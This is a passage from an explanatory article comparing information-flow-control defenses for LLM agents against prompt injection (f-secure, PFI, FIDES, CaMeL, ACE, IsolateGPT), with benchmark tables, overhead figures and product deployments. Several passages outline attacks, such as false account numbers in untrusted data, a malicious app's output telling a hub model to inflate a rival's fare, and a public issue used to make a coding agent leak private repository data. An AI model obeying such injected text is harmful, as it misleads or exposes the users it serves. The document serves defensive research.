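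The result applies only partly to the f-secure system. No model decides what the f-secure monitor lets through, so that particular attack would have no target. But supplying a false account number is an attack that stays within permitted actions. The design contains no rule against it, so no test is needed to establish that the f-secure system doesn't stop it.

Every label-based defense also depends on someone assigning the first labels correctly. Narisetty and colleagues call this the trusted base of the approach and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. The f-secure proof assumes a mapping from each piece of information to its label. If that mapping marks an attacker's text as T, the text belongs to the trusted part of Q and can change the trace without violating the theorem. This could happen without any forgery, because the system trusts the user's request by default.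 If a user copies a paragraph from a web page into the request, the page author's text reaches the planner labeled as trusted.

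## What does the protection cost, and how do other designs compare?

An f-secure planner may have to choose its next step without data that an ordinary agent could read, so the protection could make it fail some tasks. Wu and colleagues tested for this on three benchmarks from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In the single-tool benchmark, the agent types out a string one character at a time with a single typing tool. The multiple-tool benchmark has 26 typing tools, one for each letter. In the relational-data benchmark, the agent answers questions that require lookups across three linked tables.

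Wu and colleagues ran an ordinary ReAct agent, SecGPT and the f-secure system on each benchmark with four models. These are some of the rates at which the final result was correct:

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary agent | SecGPT | f-secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Single tool | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Multiple tools | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Relational data | 90.47% | 66.66% | 95.23% |
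| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Multiple tools | 9.52% | 50% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Relational data | 100% | 57.14% | 95.23% |

Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the f-secure system beat the ordinary agent in five, tied in five and lost in two. It never scored below SecGPT. Some differences are tiny. The relational-data scores appear to be out of 21 tasks, so the loss with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would mean one fewer task completed.

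The gains probably don't come from the security mechanism. Wu and colleagues suggest that SEPF, the structured format for steps, helps models plan. Differences in implementation may also explain some of the gains, because the ordinary agent ran on LangChain's own agent code and the f-secure system did not.

Wu and colleagues labeled every tool output in these tests trusted (T), so the monitor never had to withhold anything. The results show that models can work in the required format, but not how hiding data from the planner affects performance.

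The timing results have a similar gap, because they leave out the extra model calls made when the planner has to hand some of the work on untrusted data to tool-LLMs. Checking and recording a step took less than a thousandth of a second, while the model needed one to three seconds to write it. Wu and colleagues put the ratio at 0.0001. Their timing table gives about 0.00015 to 0.00065, which is still negligible. Kim and colleagues measured the overhead of extra model calls in their own system, PFI, which also sends untrusted data to a separate model. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the average time per task rose from 5.45 to 8.91 seconds, and the amount of text the models processed rose by 91%.

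### A test by the designers of a rival system

Like the f-secure system, PFI (Prompt Flow Integrity) gives its planner placeholders instead of untrusted data. The main difference is that PFI stops to ask the user before untrusted data enters an operation that needs the user's full permissions, such as sending an email, and before the planner follows instructions in untrusted text. The alert shows the data, its source and the intended use.

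Kim and colleagues compared PFI with three other agents, including IsolateGPT (formerly called SecGPT). They counted the tasks that each agent completed without any attack succeeding. The attacks included false data as well as injected instructions. In AgentBench OS, the second benchmark, agents carry out file tasks with shell commands.

| Benchmark | Ordinary agent | IsolateGPT | f-secure | PFI |
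|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 12.37% | about 10% | 40.21% | 61.86% |
| AgentBench OS | 0% | about 10% | 10.53% | 68.42% |

Kim and colleagues produced the f-secure scores by switching off two features of PFI to imitate the system, without running the original software. The scores for the ordinary agent and PFI come from GPT-4o, but the f-secure scores are described as averages, and the models are not named. They equal exactly 39 of 97 tasks and 2 of 19, which would fit a single model. If they instead cover all four models in the study, the matching AgentDojo averages are 27.84% for the ordinary agent and 55.67% for PFI. The f-secure system would still come between them, but closer to PFI than in the comparison with the GPT-4o scores.

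The scoring also favors PFI because an attack that triggered an alert counted as failed. PFI raised 144 alerts over the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and a user who approved them all would have let attacks through. Kim and colleagues also wrote 14 of the 19 AgentBench OS tasks and added false-data attacks, which are outside f-secure's stated goals. Part of the gap therefore comes from different security goals rather than lost usefulness.

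PFI also completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. With GPT-4o, it completed 61.86% of AgentDojo tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 81.44% without an attack. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent finished and PFI did not. In about three quarters of them, the model had misused a placeholder or written a poor query for the model that handles untrusted data. An f-secure planner also has to use placeholders correctly and write good queries.

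### Tasks that depend on what the data says

Kim and colleagues also attribute the f-secure system's low scores to its planner, which cannot act on untrusted data even when the user wants it to. This affects every task that Costa and colleagues call data-dependent, such as "If one of my last three emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar". An f-secure planner can do that only if the emails are trusted.

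Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks this way and measured how many each kind of agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. In the agents with label checks, software blocks a consequential tool call, such as a payment, if untrusted data may have influenced the decision to make it.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
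|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. The checks stop so many tasks because everything the agent does after reading one untrusted text counts as untrusted. FIDES completed 50%, because it keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context until the planner requests it. Travel is an exception. Many of its tools may run even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks did not reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's placeholders.

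Better models reduce that second kind of loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But however capable its model, an f-secure planner can't choose correctly between two steps when the choice depends on a fact in an email it isn't allowed to read. If all the data that such choices depend on were untrusted, a perfect f-secure planner could complete about 95% of the workspace tasks but only about 56% of the banking tasks.

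### Letting untrusted data affect the plan

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, gets around this limit by writing the decision into the plan before any data arrives. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how its planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. The program can contain a condition, so for the budget request it could have a separate model extract the figure from an outside accountant's email and then send the notification if the figure is above 1,000. Ordinary code makes the comparison, so the planner never reads the email.

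*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving the planner only the user's request, without even a list of the installed apps. The planner writes a program around imaginary apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarizes text. A later stage matches each of these to an installed app and checks the complete program against rules about where information may go. This protects against a malicious app that hides an instruction in its own description. An f-secure planner reads its tools' descriptions, and the design assumes they are trustworthy.

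However, a program can handle only the cases the planner accounted for. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The planner can't write the steps in advance because the list could contain anything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features, such as exceptions that redirect a running program, make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

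Another approach lets the planner read a very small answer. In the Dual LLM pattern, a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and the planning model normally sees only placeholders. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, because ordinary software can check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the planner.

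FIDES builds this exception into its labels. For the meeting request, it could work as follows:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted emails under a placeholder.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and the software restricts the answer to true or false.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the details of the meeting into a second placeholder.
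5. The planner passes that placeholder to the calendar tool.

The answer's label marks it as an untrusted true-or-false value, so a policy can accept it for certain actions while rejecting free text from the same emails. A single bit can't hold an instruction, but an attacker can still control whether the answer is true or false. This breaks execution trace non-compromise, because untrusted emails now affect which steps the agent takes. The influence is limited, since k such answers give an attacker at most 2^k combinations to choose from. The f-secure system could use the same method, but only with this weaker guarantee. It is unclear how many tasks this would recover, because Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests.

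PFI lets the user decide whether to approve a piece of untrusted text as an instruction. This lets the agent complete tasks that no fixed program could handle, but it relies on the user's attention. Willison warned in 2023 that people who are constantly asked for approval learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. PFI prompted the user 1.49 times per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that required approval before every tool call.

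Some researchers try to make the labels less restrictive. The join rule labels a model's answer untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, even one that had no effect on the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the sources that influenced the answer, regenerates it from those alone, and labels the new answer based on their labels. RTBAS, another design, estimates influence from the model's attention weights or uses a second model to judge it. An error in such an estimate could cause the system to label attacker-influenced text as trusted, so the guarantee would again depend partly on a model's behavior.

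### Checking what a step does

CaMeL's designers found that the Dual LLM pattern has the same weakness to false values as the f-secure system. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and an attacker changes the address the agent finds for Bob in some meeting notes.

CaMeL's interpreter records which data each value came from, so it can apply a rule such as "send email only if the recipient is trusted". If the address came from untrusted notes, the system can ask the user before sending. But someone has to write and maintain these rules, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

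FIDES also relies on label checks before tool calls. Without these checks, and after Costa and colleagues removed misjudged cases, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES, and none against a strict planner that never reads tool results. The strict planner is thus an exception to their statement that every planner allowed practical attacks without the checks. It is also the closest of the three to the f-secure design, although it has no tool-LLMs. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the three.

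These counts support the f-secure approach of hiding untrusted text from the planner, at least against injected instructions, but they provide little evidence about defending against false values. Costa and colleagues note that their policies in these tests did not check tool arguments, so even FIDES could have sent money to a false account number.

FIDES doesn't rule out implicit flows either. Costa and colleagues criticize the f-secure system's implementation for letting such flows affect plans, though they give no example. Their own guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers the data in a tool call but not what an observer could learn from which calls the agent makes. They judged full noninterference too restrictive for a useful agent.

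IsolateGPT instead separates apps from one another. A central hub plans the work, and each app runs in its own compartment with its own model. The system asks the user for permission when one app unexpectedly needs another. But the hub's model, which chooses the steps, also reads whatever the apps return, so isolation does not keep untrusted text away from it. Li, Mallick and colleagues exploited this with two ride-hailing apps, one of them malicious. The malicious app's output contained an instruction to overstate its competitor's fare, and the hub reported the inflated price to the user. In Kim and colleagues' AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded on 72% of tasks with IsolateGPT, which raised only four alerts in total.

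### Use in products

Some products now include information flow control, mostly in experimental form. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes work by a team that includes several of FIDES's designers. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an optional FIDES mode. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, can label results from public repositories as public and untrusted, and results from private repositories as private and trusted.

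These labels can stop an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding agents. An attacker uses an issue in a public repository to request information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both might copy the private information into a public comment. The labels record that the agent has read both untrusted and private material, and a policy then prevents it from posting publicly.

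Confidentiality labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. Suppose Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unreleased sales figures and another from Marco asking about sales. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco the second. A reply that draws on both gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own.

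Copilot CLI's experimental mode keeps one label for the agent's whole context and updates it after every tool result. This is close to the ordinary agent with label checks, which lost half its tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests, although Copilot CLI can ask the user instead of blocking an action. So far, the mode covers only some of the tools on GitHub's server and none on other servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, has a security module closer to the full FIDES design. The module can hide untrusted results behind placeholders and send questions about them to a quarantined model.

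Adding a new server to Microsoft's experimental gateway takes work, because each tool needs a description of its output, a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and a policy. Microsoft presents the approach as a way to ask users for approval less often, but doesn't report how many approvals it avoids or how many tasks it prevents from being completed. Microsoft and Costa et al. both suggest telling the planner about labels and policies so that it can choose steps that won't trigger a block or an alert.
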